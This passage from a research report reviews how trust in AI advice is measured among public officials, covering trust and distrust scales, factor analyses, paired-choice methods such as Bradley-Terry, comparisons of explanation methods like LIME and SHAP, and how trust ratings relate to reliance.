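and alpha is 12 ÷ 11 × (1 − 12 ÷ 76.4), or about 0.92. Most readers would take that as evidence of an excellent scale for one attitude. But the mean of the trust items and the mean of the reversed distrust items would correlate at only 0.40, so knowing how much someone trusts the system would reveal fairly little about how much they distrust it.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If items correlate at 0.2 on average, a three-item scale has an alpha of 0.43 and a twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.75. A long questionnaire can therefore reach an acceptable alpha even when its items have little in common.

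A very high alpha from a few items comes instead from strong correlations between them. McGrath and colleagues report an alpha of 0.97 for their three-item form, which implies that the items correlate at about 0.92 on average. People evidently gave nearly the same answer to all three items, so the form is precise but measures something narrow. The high correlation also suggests that respondents hardly distinguish between calling an AI reliable, which is a judgement of its trustworthiness, and saying that they can trust it.

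Even a reliable scale measures one person imprecisely. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and alpha is 0.94, the typical error in an individual's score is 1.3 × √(1 − 0.94), or about 0.3 points. A counsellor who scores 5.0 could plausibly have a true score from 4.4 to 5.6. Averages over many counsellors are much more precise, so a manager could use the scale to compare two large groups, but a half-point difference between two colleagues could easily be measurement error.

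### Validity

A trust scale is valid if its score reflects trust rather than something else. Seven questions about how modern the screen looks could have an alpha of 0.95 and still not measure trust. No single statistic can establish validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence.

One test of a trust scale is whether its scores differ between systems that deserve different amounts of trust. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 American online participants two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the AI worked well and in the other it failed. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the seven trust items, the chatbot scored 4.57 when it worked well and 2.00 when it failed, and the car scored 4.10 and 2.06.

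McGrath and colleagues obtained similar results with written scenarios. In their first study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. In the second, another 270 read about systems that acted with or without integrity. Overall scores on Jian's scale differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, scores on the short form also differed between good and bad assistants, both for performance and for integrity, although none of the form's three items mentions integrity.

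These tests are easy because almost any question about trust would separate a normal chatbot from one that cannot compare two numbers. Officials more often have to compare a model that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, or the same model with and without an explanation. In the Dutch police experiment, even congruent advice raised trust by only about a third of a standard deviation. The videos and scenarios don't show whether a scale would detect differences of that size.

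Researchers also check that scores correlate with related attitudes and not with unrelated ones. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, people with a general tendency to trust machines mostly gave higher scores, though less consistently when the system performed badly. A general tendency to trust other people made little difference to scores. These results give the scale some mild support, and they are evidence against the assumption that people who trust others will also trust software.

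Finally, trust scores should predict related outcomes, such as whether people intend to use the system. In the first two studies, trust and a few background variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. However, participants had only read about the system, and they stated their intentions minutes after rating their trust. Intentions are also poor evidence of what officials do with real advice.

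### One score or two for Jian's scale

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension because they found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between the two. If that is right, researchers can reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve items, but if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, that average mixes them.

Factor analysis tests this by comparing how well different models reproduce the answers. A one-factor model assumes that a single underlying attitude produces all the correlations among the items. A two-factor model allows for two attitudes, which may be correlated. Scharowski and colleagues fitted both models to the 2,970 sets of answers from their video experiment.

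| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between predicted and actual correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on a model with unrelated items) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model failed all three measures, and the two-factor model passed two. Scharowski and colleagues therefore strongly advise against reverse-scoring the distrust items or calculating an overall score. They recommend calculating separate means for the trust and distrust items, which had alphas of 0.94 and 0.88.

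The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Much of this correlation arose because the faulty AI both lowered trust and raised distrust. The means and standard deviations for the four videos imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Trust and distrust are therefore more distinct in an office, where everyone rates the same system, than the −0.70 suggests.

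The two scores also related differently to people's feelings. Trust had a moderate correlation with positive emotions (0.41), and distrust had a much weaker one (−0.17). Negative emotions correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, each pair of correlations should be about equal in size.

The two-factor model still does not describe the scale well. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), recommended dropping "wary", which was almost equally related to trust and distrust, and "familiar", which was only weakly related to either. Even without these two items, the model fitted acceptably for only one of the four videos. The published version keeps all twelve items. Researchers who calculate the trust score should at least check whether their conclusions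 change when they leave out "familiar".

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, in an exploratory analysis of their first study and again in their second. Yet they averaged all twelve items and concluded that the scale is fit for measuring trust in AI. They reasoned in part that the whole scale's high internal consistency (alpha of 0.94) suggests that the items measure something similar. But as the calculation with 12 items shows, two fairly distinct attitudes can produce almost the same alpha. They also did not report a direct comparison between a one-factor and a two-factor model. The two models they compared both had two factors and differed only in the placement of the "wary" item.

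They argue more convincingly that trust and distrust may both be part of a broader attitude. An overall score would then be reasonable, much as an exam mark can combine algebra and geometry. The large differences between good and bad systems in their studies fit this view, but would also fit two separate attitudes that respond to the same faults.

The second factor could also come from the wording, since all of the distrust items are negative and all of the trust items are positive. Some people agree with most statements, and others overlook that an item is negative, so negative items can group together whatever they are about. Both teams acknowledge this. Scharowski and colleagues reply that the distinction between trust and distrust has a basis in theory, which is true but does not rule out an effect of wording. A better test would include items such as "I am not confident in the AI" and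 "The AI is not deceptive". If answers group by content, trust and distrust are separate, and if they group by wording, the second factor is probably an artefact.

No fixed cutoff determines when two factors correlate highly enough to be treated as one. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues that covers benevolence, integrity and competence. Models with two and three factors fitted almost equally well, and benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so the researchers merged them. The correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust is about −0.77 after allowing for measurement error, so trust and distrust could be considerably more distinct than benevolence and integrity were.

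The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks because all three items in the short form belong to the trust factor, which makes it in effect a brief version of the trust score that Scharowski and colleagues recommend. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale is another substitute. In the video experiment, it fitted a single factor well (RMSEA 0.073, SRMR 0.021, CFI 0.986), had an alpha of 0.95 and correlated at 0.93 with Jian's trust score. But only one of its eight items measures distrust, so the analysis could hardly have found a second factor. Neither the short form nor Hoffman's scale is suitable for measuring distrust.

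That loss can matter in an office. A new counsellor who has never seen the software might answer 1 ("not at all") to every item, which gives her 1.0 for both trust and distrust and 3.5 overall. An experienced colleague who knows that the software's ratings are good for people with long work records and poor for recent arrivals might score 4.0 for trust and 5.2 for distrust, which also makes 3.5 overall. The new counsellor needs information about the system, while her colleague may already have well-calibrated trust. Scharowski and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that someone trusts to write poems but not to find scientific literature. Separate scores for trust and distrust would still not show which ratings the experienced counsellor distrusts, so researchers would need to ask her about particular cases.

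For now, it is safer to report the trust and distrust scores separately, because readers can calculate an overall score from the two means (7/12 of the trust score plus 5/12 of the reversed distrust score) but cannot recover the separate scores from the overall one.

### Newer scales for generative AI

Trust scales written for older machines do not cover everything people might trust or distrust in a conversational system. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 72 items from existing questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. They used answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to reduce these to 22 items, then tested the shorter scale on another 1,426 people. The items form four groups: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The model fitted the data well (RMSEA 0.055, CFI 0.956).

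Four of the five items for perceived risk are distrust items from Jian's scale, and they stayed separate from competence trust even in this much larger collection of items. That supports the case for a second dimension, though all five are again negatively worded. The scale as a whole would be an odd choice for officials because its measure of affective trust includes calling the AI a close friend. A claims specialist who uses a language model to find the right regulation could score very low on affective trust without doubting the tool.

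Sun and colleagues also found that people in the two countries answered some items differently even when their underlying level of trust was the same. If researchers use a translated scale to compare officials in different countries, a gap in average scores may likewise come from the items rather than from trust.

A ten-item scale from China has a more serious problem for anyone interested in explanations, because its three items about them are hypothetical. They ask whether people would trust generative AI more if it explained how it works, explained its outputs or gave its sources. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed the scale for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, using 14 initial items and a main survey of 934 people. They call the three hypothetical items transparency-grounded trust. Three other items are about the AI's capability, and four are about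 its warmth and social skills. The overall score is the mean of the three subscales, each from 1 to 5.

Those last three items measure how much people want explanations, not how much they trust the AI. Suppose one official scores 2 for capability, 2 for warmth and 5 for transparency, because she finds the AI's lack of explanations unacceptable, giving her an overall score of 3.0. A colleague who has the same low opinion of the AI but no interest in explanations scores 1 for transparency and 1.7 overall. The scale would rank the first official as considerably more trusting. Lai and colleagues' data give this concern some support. Once they took the other two subscales into account, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. An agency could still use the three items on their own to find out which staff want explanations.

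Many other questionnaires are appearing. Lai and colleagues list eight trust measures for generative or automated AI from 2025 and 2026. Their components range from competence and reliability to "suspension of critical judgment" and "symbolic bonding". Two studies that both report "trust in generative AI" may therefore have measured quite different things.

### A scale for one piece of advice

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue that most trust scales cover a system's qualities and so measure perceived trustworthiness. Their scale instead covers one particular piece of advice. It has five trust items, such as feeling comfortable about following the advice, and five distrust items, such as thinking it could pose health risks. A short form uses two of each.

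A language model wrote 60 candidate items. Software removed the unstable and repetitive ones, leaving 28, and ratings by ten experts narrowed these to a final 10. Thirty members of the public then judged how clear the items were. In the main study, 385 people in the United Kingdom read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. They then read advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaire.

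The two-factor model fitted well (RMSEA 0.07, CFI 0.98), and significantly better than a single factor. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.84, even more strongly than in the video experiment. Alphas were 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, trust scores correlated at 0.35 with switching to that advice, compared with 0.24 for Jian's scale, though the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

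That comparison also favors the new scale, because several of its items are about following or relying on the advice, and people answered them just after deciding whether to follow it. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer would have looked inconsistent if they then said they felt uneasy about doing so.

Even so, this is the most useful model for studying officials' decisions, because checking calibration across cases requires a rating for each prediction. A version for the employment office could ask the counsellor whether she feels comfortable basing this man's rating on the prediction, and whether doing so could harm him. This would be a new scale, so the results from British patients' decisions might not apply to it.

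### Validation with officials

None of these validation studies was designed to test a scale on officials. Scharowski, McGrath, Kopka, Sun, Lai and their colleagues recruited participants through online panels or survey platforms. Some participants may work for a government, but the researchers did not analyse them separately. Selten and colleagues used their trust items with serving police officers, which shows that officers can answer such questions, but their experiment was about recommendations and did not test the questionnaire.

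The results for online participants might not apply to officials, partly because officials may interpret the items differently. "Provides security" might suggest data protection to a counsellor and physical safety to a police officer. "Harmful" could mean harmful to the jobseeker, or to the counsellor's own position if she follows a wrong prediction. Officials also answer for their decisions and work with the same system for years, whereas participants in the video experiment watched an AI for a few minutes and had nothing at stake.

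Rewording a trust questionnaire to suit a particular office can make it less clear what the questionnaire measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers alter the questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, and note that researchers rarely check the altered version. Even replacing "system" with "AI" may affect the ratings, since research has found that such terms influence how people judge a technology. Replacing "system" with "explanation" also changes what people are rating.

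A full validation needs more officials than most agencies could provide. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten, and ideally twenty, responses for each quantity that a model estimates. The two-factor model of Jian's scale estimates 25, so validating it takes 250 to 500 people. The European field experiment with SHAP explanations involved only 156 counsellors, and the police study 124 officers. Switching to the three-item form would not solve this, because a one-factor model of three items always fits perfectly, so its fit cannot be tested. Several agencies could use identical items and combine their data, as the earlier version of Scharowski and colleagues' paper suggests for studies that are too small on their own.

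A single agency can still run some useful checks on its questionnaire. It could ask roughly 30 officials whether each item is clear, as Kopka and colleagues did with members of the public, and what the officials had in mind when they answered. It could also show officials two sets of old predictions with their outcomes, one from the real model and one with extra errors added. If the average trust score is no lower for the worse set, the questionnaire is unsuitable for studying calibration in that office, however high its alpha.

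## Asking officials to choose between explanation methods

Officials rate one explanation at a time on a trust scale. An agency choosing an explanation method for its counsellors' screens could instead show counsellors two explanations of the same prediction and ask which they would trust more. Their choices can reveal differences that ratings miss. A counsellor might rate both the feature attribution and the counterfactual 6 out of 7, yet pick the attribution whenever she has to choose. Choices also avoid the problem that one official's 5 may be another's 6, because each official only compares one explanation with the other.

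### Five ways to ask

The simplest format is a forced choice. The counsellor reads about the warehouse worker and his 71% risk, sees two explanations side by side and has to pick one. Four kinds of explanation (attribution, counterfactual, similar cases and language-model text) make six pairs, so she gives six answers and reads each explanation three times. Ten kinds would make 45 pairs. Each answer is quick, but it doesn't show whether she had a clear favourite or was nearly guessing.

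With a graded preference, she sees the same pair and answers on a scale, for example from "strongly prefer the first" to "strongly prefer the second", with "no preference" in the middle. This takes little extra time and records how strong her preference is. But it shares a weakness with ratings, because some people avoid the ends of any scale.

In a full ranking, an official puts all four explanations in order of trust. The ranking shows which explanation she trusts more in each of the six possible pairs, but she has to keep all four in mind at once and may order the middle ones carelessly. A best-worst choice is easier because she picks only the explanation she trusts most and the one she trusts least. Her two picks show the order in five of the six pairs, all except the pair she didn't pick.

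Attribute-based designs, often called conjoint experiments, vary several features of an explanation at once. An agency might vary the type (attribution or counterfactual), the format (chart or sentence) and whether the screen also gives the model's past accuracy. That makes eight versions and 28 possible pairs. Each official judges perhaps eight of those pairs, drawn at random, and researchers compare how often officials choose versions with and without each feature. If officials choose 65% of the versions that give past accuracy but only 52% of the attributions, past accuracy matters more to them than the type of explanation. The design needs many answers, and some combinations may make no sense, but it can separate the effect of an explanation method from the effect of its format.

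Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, used a related design with British citizens. They varied descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, and measured trust and perceived control instead of asking for a choice. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered citizens' sense of control. The researchers would have missed the second effect if they had measured only trust, and a single choice between two explanations can hide a trade-off in the same way.

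### Turning choices into strengths

Researchers usually summarise paired choices with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each method a strength, s, which determines how often people choose it:

probability of choosing A over B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

In an invented example, 30 officials each judge three pairs.

| Pair | Result | Probability from strengths of 4, 2 and 1 |
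|---|---|---|
| Attribution against counterfactual | 20 to 10 | 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Counterfactual against similar cases | 20 to 10 | 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67% |
| Attribution against similar cases | 24 to 6 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% |

Strengths of 4 for attribution, 2 for the counterfactual and 1 for similar cases reproduce all three results exactly. Software can find them by starting with a guess and applying this formula to each method until the numbers stop changing:

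new strength = wins ÷ sum over opponents of [number of comparisons ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)]

Attribution won 44 comparisons, so the formula gives it a strength of 44 ÷ (30 ÷ 6 + 30 ÷ 5) = 44 ÷ 11 = 4, the same as before. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same probabilities. Researchers therefore fix one value, here by setting the weakest method's strength to 1.

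The third pair tests the model. The first two results imply that officials should choose attribution over similar cases by 4 to 1, and they did. If they had split 15 to 15 on that pair, no set of strengths would have fitted all three results.

With 30 officials, the strength estimates are rough. A result of 20 to 10 has a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 81%, which just includes an even split. Only the 24 to 6 result (63% to 90%) clearly shows a preference. A full analysis must also allow for each official having answered three times.

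A strength of 4 means that the odds of officials choosing attribution over similar cases are 4 to 1, not that they trust it four times as much. The strengths describe how consistently officials choose a method, so a large ratio can come from a small difference in trust. If all 30 officials trusted attribution slightly more than the alternatives, they might choose it every time, and its estimated strength would have no upper limit.

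### The same strengths with high trust or none

The strengths would also be 4, 2 and 1 if officials trusted all three methods, or none of them. We can write each strength as e to the power of v, where v is the value officials place on the method. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on v(A) − v(B), so raising or lowering every value by the same amount doesn't change it.

Officials in one office might give the three methods average trust ratings of 6.2, 5.9 and 5.6 out of 7, while officials in another give them 2.2, 1.9 and 1.6. Both groups could make the choices in the table. A manager who saw only the strengths would install the attribution method in both offices, even though officials in the second have little trust in any of the three.

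Adding "neither" as an option reveals the difference, because it then has a strength in the model too. Suppose its strength is 1 in the first office and 16 in the second.

| Share choosing the method over "neither" | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 80% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | 67% | 11% |
| Similar cases | 50% | 6% |

When an official answers "neither," researchers don't learn which method she prefers. They can instead ask for a forced choice, then ask whether she would trust the chosen explanation enough to use it. Alternatively, they can add an absolute trust rating for each method. They should also ask officials who answer "neither" why, since an official may distrust both explanations or not need one.

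### Ties and cycles

Some officials will see no difference between two explanations, and how these ties are treated affects the result. If 12 officials prefer attribution, 6 prefer the counterfactual and 12 see no difference, dropping the ties gives a ratio of 2 to 1. Splitting them equally gives 18 to 12, or 1.5 to 1. A forced choice would also give about 18 to 12 if undecided officials picked at random. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model keeps the ratio of 2 to 1 and estimates the frequency of ties separately. Offering two kinds of tie, "both equally good" and "both equally poor", is more informative than a single tie option because the two answers have opposite implications for the agency.

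Preferences can also be circular. An official may choose attribution over the counterfactual, the counterfactual over similar cases, and similar cases over attribution. She may have answered carelessly, since random answers to three pairs produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But she may also have used a different standard for each pair, such as detail for one and ease of reading for another. Asking her to rank the three methods would have hidden the cycle, because a ranking must put them in a consistent order.

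A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose 30 officials rank three explanation methods from best to worst. Ten rank them attribution, counterfactual, similar cases; ten rank them counterfactual, similar cases, attribution; and ten rank them similar cases, attribution, counterfactual. Attribution then beats counterfactual, counterfactual beats similar cases, and similar cases beats attribution, each by 20 to 10. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three methods equal strengths and predict a 15 to 15 split for every pair. Researchers who reported only the strengths would conclude that the officials had no preferences, although each of the three groups had clear ones. The agency could let officials choose their own display.

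### Preferences that change from case to case

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) asked 104 online participants to compare full and contrastive explanations of what a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone did, in three situations each. A full explanation gave all the reasons for an action. A contrastive explanation answered the question "why this action instead of that one?" and left out reasons irrelevant to the difference. Participants rated their preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring the full explanation to strongly preferring the contrastive one.

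They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others. They showed no significant preference in the remaining two, though in one the answers formed two clusters, so an average would have hidden the disagreement. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation fails when it addresses the wrong alternative. In one situation, it explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Similarly, an explanation of why the warehouse worker's risk is "high" and not "medium" may not help a counsellor who expected "low".

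Trust followed a different pattern from preference. Before stating their preferences, participants had used either contrastive explanations, full explanations or none, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Median trust was 3.5 to 3.7 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones, a significant difference for both systems. Without any explanation it was 3.3 to 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either. Asking participants to choose between the two explanations could not have shown that giving no explanation might have done just as well. The full explanation was also always labelled "explanation 1", so the label or position may have influenced preferences.

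Preferences among counterfactuals vary with the subject too. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), participants chose between counterfactuals from three methods. They had no significant preference in 430 comparisons about credit. In cases about lung cancer, they preferred DiCE, which generates new examples, to FACE, which picks existing ones (p = 0.014). With a third dataset, they leaned slightly towards FACE, but not significantly. An agency should therefore test explanations on the kinds of cases it handles and look at the results for each kind before combining them.

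Developers also cannot assume that people will prefer the counterfactual with the smallest change, which is the one software usually selects. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual closest to the original case only 64% of the time.

### LIME, SHAP and the limits of popularity

Most comparisons of attribution methods have involved LIME and SHAP. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations with users and found SHAP in 33 and LIME in 30. Three studies from 2021 to 2024 compared attribution methods, but each participant saw only one method, so none chose between methods directly.

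In the earliest study, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people from a university environment predictions of a consultancy's sales. Participants said that LIME had helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases and that SHAP had done so in 82, a difference well within chance. A group without explanations said they understood the prediction in only 7 of 200 cases, but they had answered a slightly different question. Although LIME and SHAP were similarly popular, they gave different reasons for the same prediction. In one case, LIME listed the hours that sales staff spent in meetings as the main factor, while SHAP listed meetings about top clients.

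In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested whether people also learned more from the explanation method they preferred. The 36 participants, all students with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a text as human or machine-written, before and after seeing explanations of its decisions on other texts. They found LIME the most useful, rating it 3.60 out of 5 on average for helping them understand the detector's decisions, against 3.06 for SHAP. But after they saw LIME explanations, their accuracy at predicting the detector fell from 74% to 64%. With SHAP it rose from 76% to 78%, which was not a significant change. The researchers suspect that participants liked LIME because its explanations were shorter, showing only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored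 every word.

*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared four attribution methods in a study of 371 participants, who judged either credit applicants or criminal defendants. The results for credit were:

| Shown with the prediction | Trust in the predictions (1 to 5) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.57 | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 3.53 | 55% |
| SHAP | 3.42 | 76% |
| No explanation | 3.27 | 62% |
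| Integrated gradients | 2.90 | 74% |

Participants trusted LIME and SmoothGrad most but made the fewest correct decisions with them. Each group had only about 30 people, so the small difference in trust between LIME and SHAP could easily be due to chance. The difference in accuracy was much larger, but it did not appear in the cases about defendants, where participants were right 58% of the time with LIME and 57% with SHAP. These studies therefore show that an agency could choose the method people like most and end up with worse decisions, but not that SHAP is generally better.

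### What child welfare screeners chose

Direct comparisons by serving officials appear to be rare. The clearest example is *Sibyl*, in which Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare screeners in a Colorado county on ways to explain a risk score from 1 to 20. They designed five displays. The first used SHAP to list the factors that had raised or lowered the score. The second let screeners change a factor and see the new score, the third showed similar past cases, the fourth ranked the factors by their overall importance to the model, and the fifth described the children who had received a given score in the past.

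Screeners objected to the similar cases before the formal test, saying they are discouraged from basing decisions on past cases that merely seem similar because it can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers dropped that display. Most of the Allegheny workers asked about similar cases had expected them to be useful, so even officials in the same profession can disagree about a type of explanation.

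Thirteen screeners then worked through up to seven cases each, 73 in total. The cases used real descriptions of the allegations but simulated data for the model. After each case, the screeners marked which displays had helped.

| Display | Share of cases in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors behind this score | 91.8% |
| Past children with a given score | 20.5% |
| Changing a factor | 16.4% |
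| Overall importance of factors | 0% |

The preference for a list of factors is too strong to dismiss, but several things could have exaggerated it. Only 13 people took part. The list was the default page, so it was the easiest to find. Screeners could also mark any number of displays and never had to choose between two, so a low figure may mean that they had not needed a display or had not opened it.

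The purpose of the explanation also mattered. Screeners thought changing factors could be valuable for reviewing past decisions, and the overall importance of factors could be useful in training. If the researchers had asked which display would best help a new colleague understand the model, the ranking might have been quite different. A comparison should therefore name the task, such as deciding whether to doubt a particular score.

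In other research, police staff were asked about their needs but not to choose between methods. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* reports that usability and usefulness mattered a great deal to Dutch police employees who used a text classifier. The predictive policing study by Mehrotra and colleagues did compare types of explanation, and participants found some more useful than others, but none of the 180 participants had ever worked for the police.

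### Language models as respondents

Because officials are hard to recruit, researchers may be tempted to ask a language model to play their part. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations in four roles, none of them a public official: machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager and non-technical end user. The language model scored each explanation separately from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness to the model being explained, rather than choosing between pairs as the name "Arena" might suggest.

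SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, and DiCE for clarity and for helping people act. Permutation importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their overall effect on accuracy, scored highest for simplicity. The end-user role generally produced the lowest scores, partly because the instructions described the end user as someone with no technical background who wants "a clear, simple explanation". Scores produced with a similar instruction for a caseworker would reflect what the researchers already believed about caseworkers.

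To test the language model's scores, the researchers had 48 people rate some of the same explanations. The correlation between people and the model was 0.69 across 32 average ratings, which covered four explanations on eight qualities. It could be high simply because both gave better scores for clarity than for, say, transparency. An agency needs to know whether the model gives the highest scores to the explanations people prefer. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for helping people act, and each rests on only four explanations. All four concerned a single telecoms customer and came from SHAP or DiCE, so the scores for the other three methods were not checked against human ratings.

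One of the eight qualities was "trust calibration", meaning how well an explanation helps people adjust their trust. The language model scored explanations on this quality, but no one tested whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones. A high score is therefore a forecast that an explanation will improve calibration.

Simulated respondents can still save officials' time. An agency with twelve draft displays could use a language model to find confusing wording and discard the weakest drafts, then ask officials about the remaining four. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend such scores as a supplement to human studies. A language model cannot replace officials' answers, because officials' trust depends partly on experience with the system, time pressure and the risk of blame. Disagreements among officials also matter, and 17,252 evaluations from one language model are weak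 evidence of how 30 counsellors differ. An agency that wants to rely on simulated choices should first check them against real choices by its own staff, using pairs that were not in the model's instructions.

### Other reasons for preferring an explanation

A preference shows warranted trust only if officials choose the more faithful explanation. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol (2025) caution that no known method is guaranteed to reflect a model fully. Officials usually cannot see how faithful an explanation is, so they may choose based on what they can see.

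The length of an explanation can affect which one people prefer. After a Colorado screener complained of "too many factors listed", researchers cut the default display to ten. In a study by Peixoto and colleagues, only three people with sight loss compared LIME and SHAP explanations, judging them on behalf of an invented traffic manager. They found that the detailed versions contained more information but the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. A shorter explanation may be the better choice for a busy official, but researchers who want to compare methods should show the same number of factors for each.

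Visual design can have a similar effect. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts saw SHAP as a plot and DiCE as a table. Someone who prefers SHAP may like plots, and might choose DiCE's counterfactuals if they were plotted too. When methods can't be shown in the same format, researchers can at least use an attribute-based design to measure how much of the preference comes from the format.

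The effect of familiarity is harder to remove. Screeners in Colorado already listed risk factors and protective factors side by side in their meetings, and asked for a display that did the same. Their familiarity with this format makes it easy to use, which is a good reason to adopt it, but they might have come to like another format after a month of practice. Researchers can give officials practice with every method before the comparison and repeat the questions a few weeks later.

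The most troublesome influence on officials' choices may be whether an explanation agrees with their own view. When Zytek and colleagues asked screeners what had made them trust the model, the most common reason was that they agreed with its score. One participant in the lung cancer comparison justified a choice by saying that smoking "is such a strong indicator", which is a belief about cancer, not about the model. A counsellor who thinks people stay out of work mainly because of their age may likewise choose whichever explanation puts age at the top. Researchers can detect this by recording her own estimate first, then comparing her choices when she agrees with the prediction and when she doesn't.

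Researchers can also test whether officials' preferences are related to faithfulness. For some cases, they could pair the real attribution with an altered copy in which the factors have swapped weights, and tell officials about the alteration afterwards. Officials would need a way to check the attributions, such as seeing how the model scored similar people. If only 16 of 30 officials choose the real attribution, they can hardly tell it from the altered one, and their preference for attributions over counterfactuals is no evidence that attributions deserve more trust.

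## Whether trust ratings match behaviour and decision quality

Officials may prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness, and their trust ratings could be misleading for the same reason. If the average trust rating rises from 4.6 to 5.4 after an agency adds explanations, the agency still needs to know whether officials follow the AI more, and whether they do so in the right cases. In most experiments, people who report more trust follow the AI somewhat more, but there is little evidence that they are better at judging when to follow it.

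Few of these experiments involved officials. Among the Dutch police officers who chose between escape routes, higher trust ratings were associated with following the advice more often, but the scenarios had no right answer, so the study could not show whether the officers' choices were correct.

### Ratings and reliance in the same people

The student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues also tested how closely trust ratings match reliance. The 298 people who finished it imagined working in a university's support office and judged 15 students each, using predictions from an AI that was right about 11 of them. They then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 on a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire.

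The average trust rating was 3.22, and participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases. Across participants, the correlation between trust rating and agreement rate was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35). About half of the participants had to decide before they saw the AI's prediction, so the researchers could calculate their switch rate. It averaged 35% and also had a correlation of 0.25 with trust (0.09 to 0.39). The correlation between agreement rate and switch rate was 0.70.

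A correlation of 0.25 means differences in trust ratings account for only about 6% of the differences in agreement with the AI. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 58% of people with above-average trust agree with the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An agency could not use such ratings to identify which counsellors follow the AI too readily.

The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.25, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of a person's tendency to agree. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing in every case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to the actual 12.5. The effect of luck was somewhat smaller than this, since some students were easier to judge than others, but it still weakened the correlation.

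Coincidental agreement could also have weakened the correlation. The switch rate excludes such agreement, and its correlation with trust was no higher. But the switch rate is an even rougher measure, because each participant disagreed with the AI in only a handful of cases.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between trust ratings and behaviour when people rated their trust after every decision. The 218 participants, 40% of whom had selected job applicants before, judged six applicants for a post in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score, then gave their own score from 0 to 100. Three of the AI's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. The further participants departed from the AI's scores, the less they trusted it, with correlations of −0.49 for accurate scores and −0.57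 for inaccurate ones.

The method may explain part of the improvement. A distance on a 100-point scale contains more information than a yes or no. Participants also rated their trust just after accepting or correcting the AI's score, so some may have chosen a rating to match.

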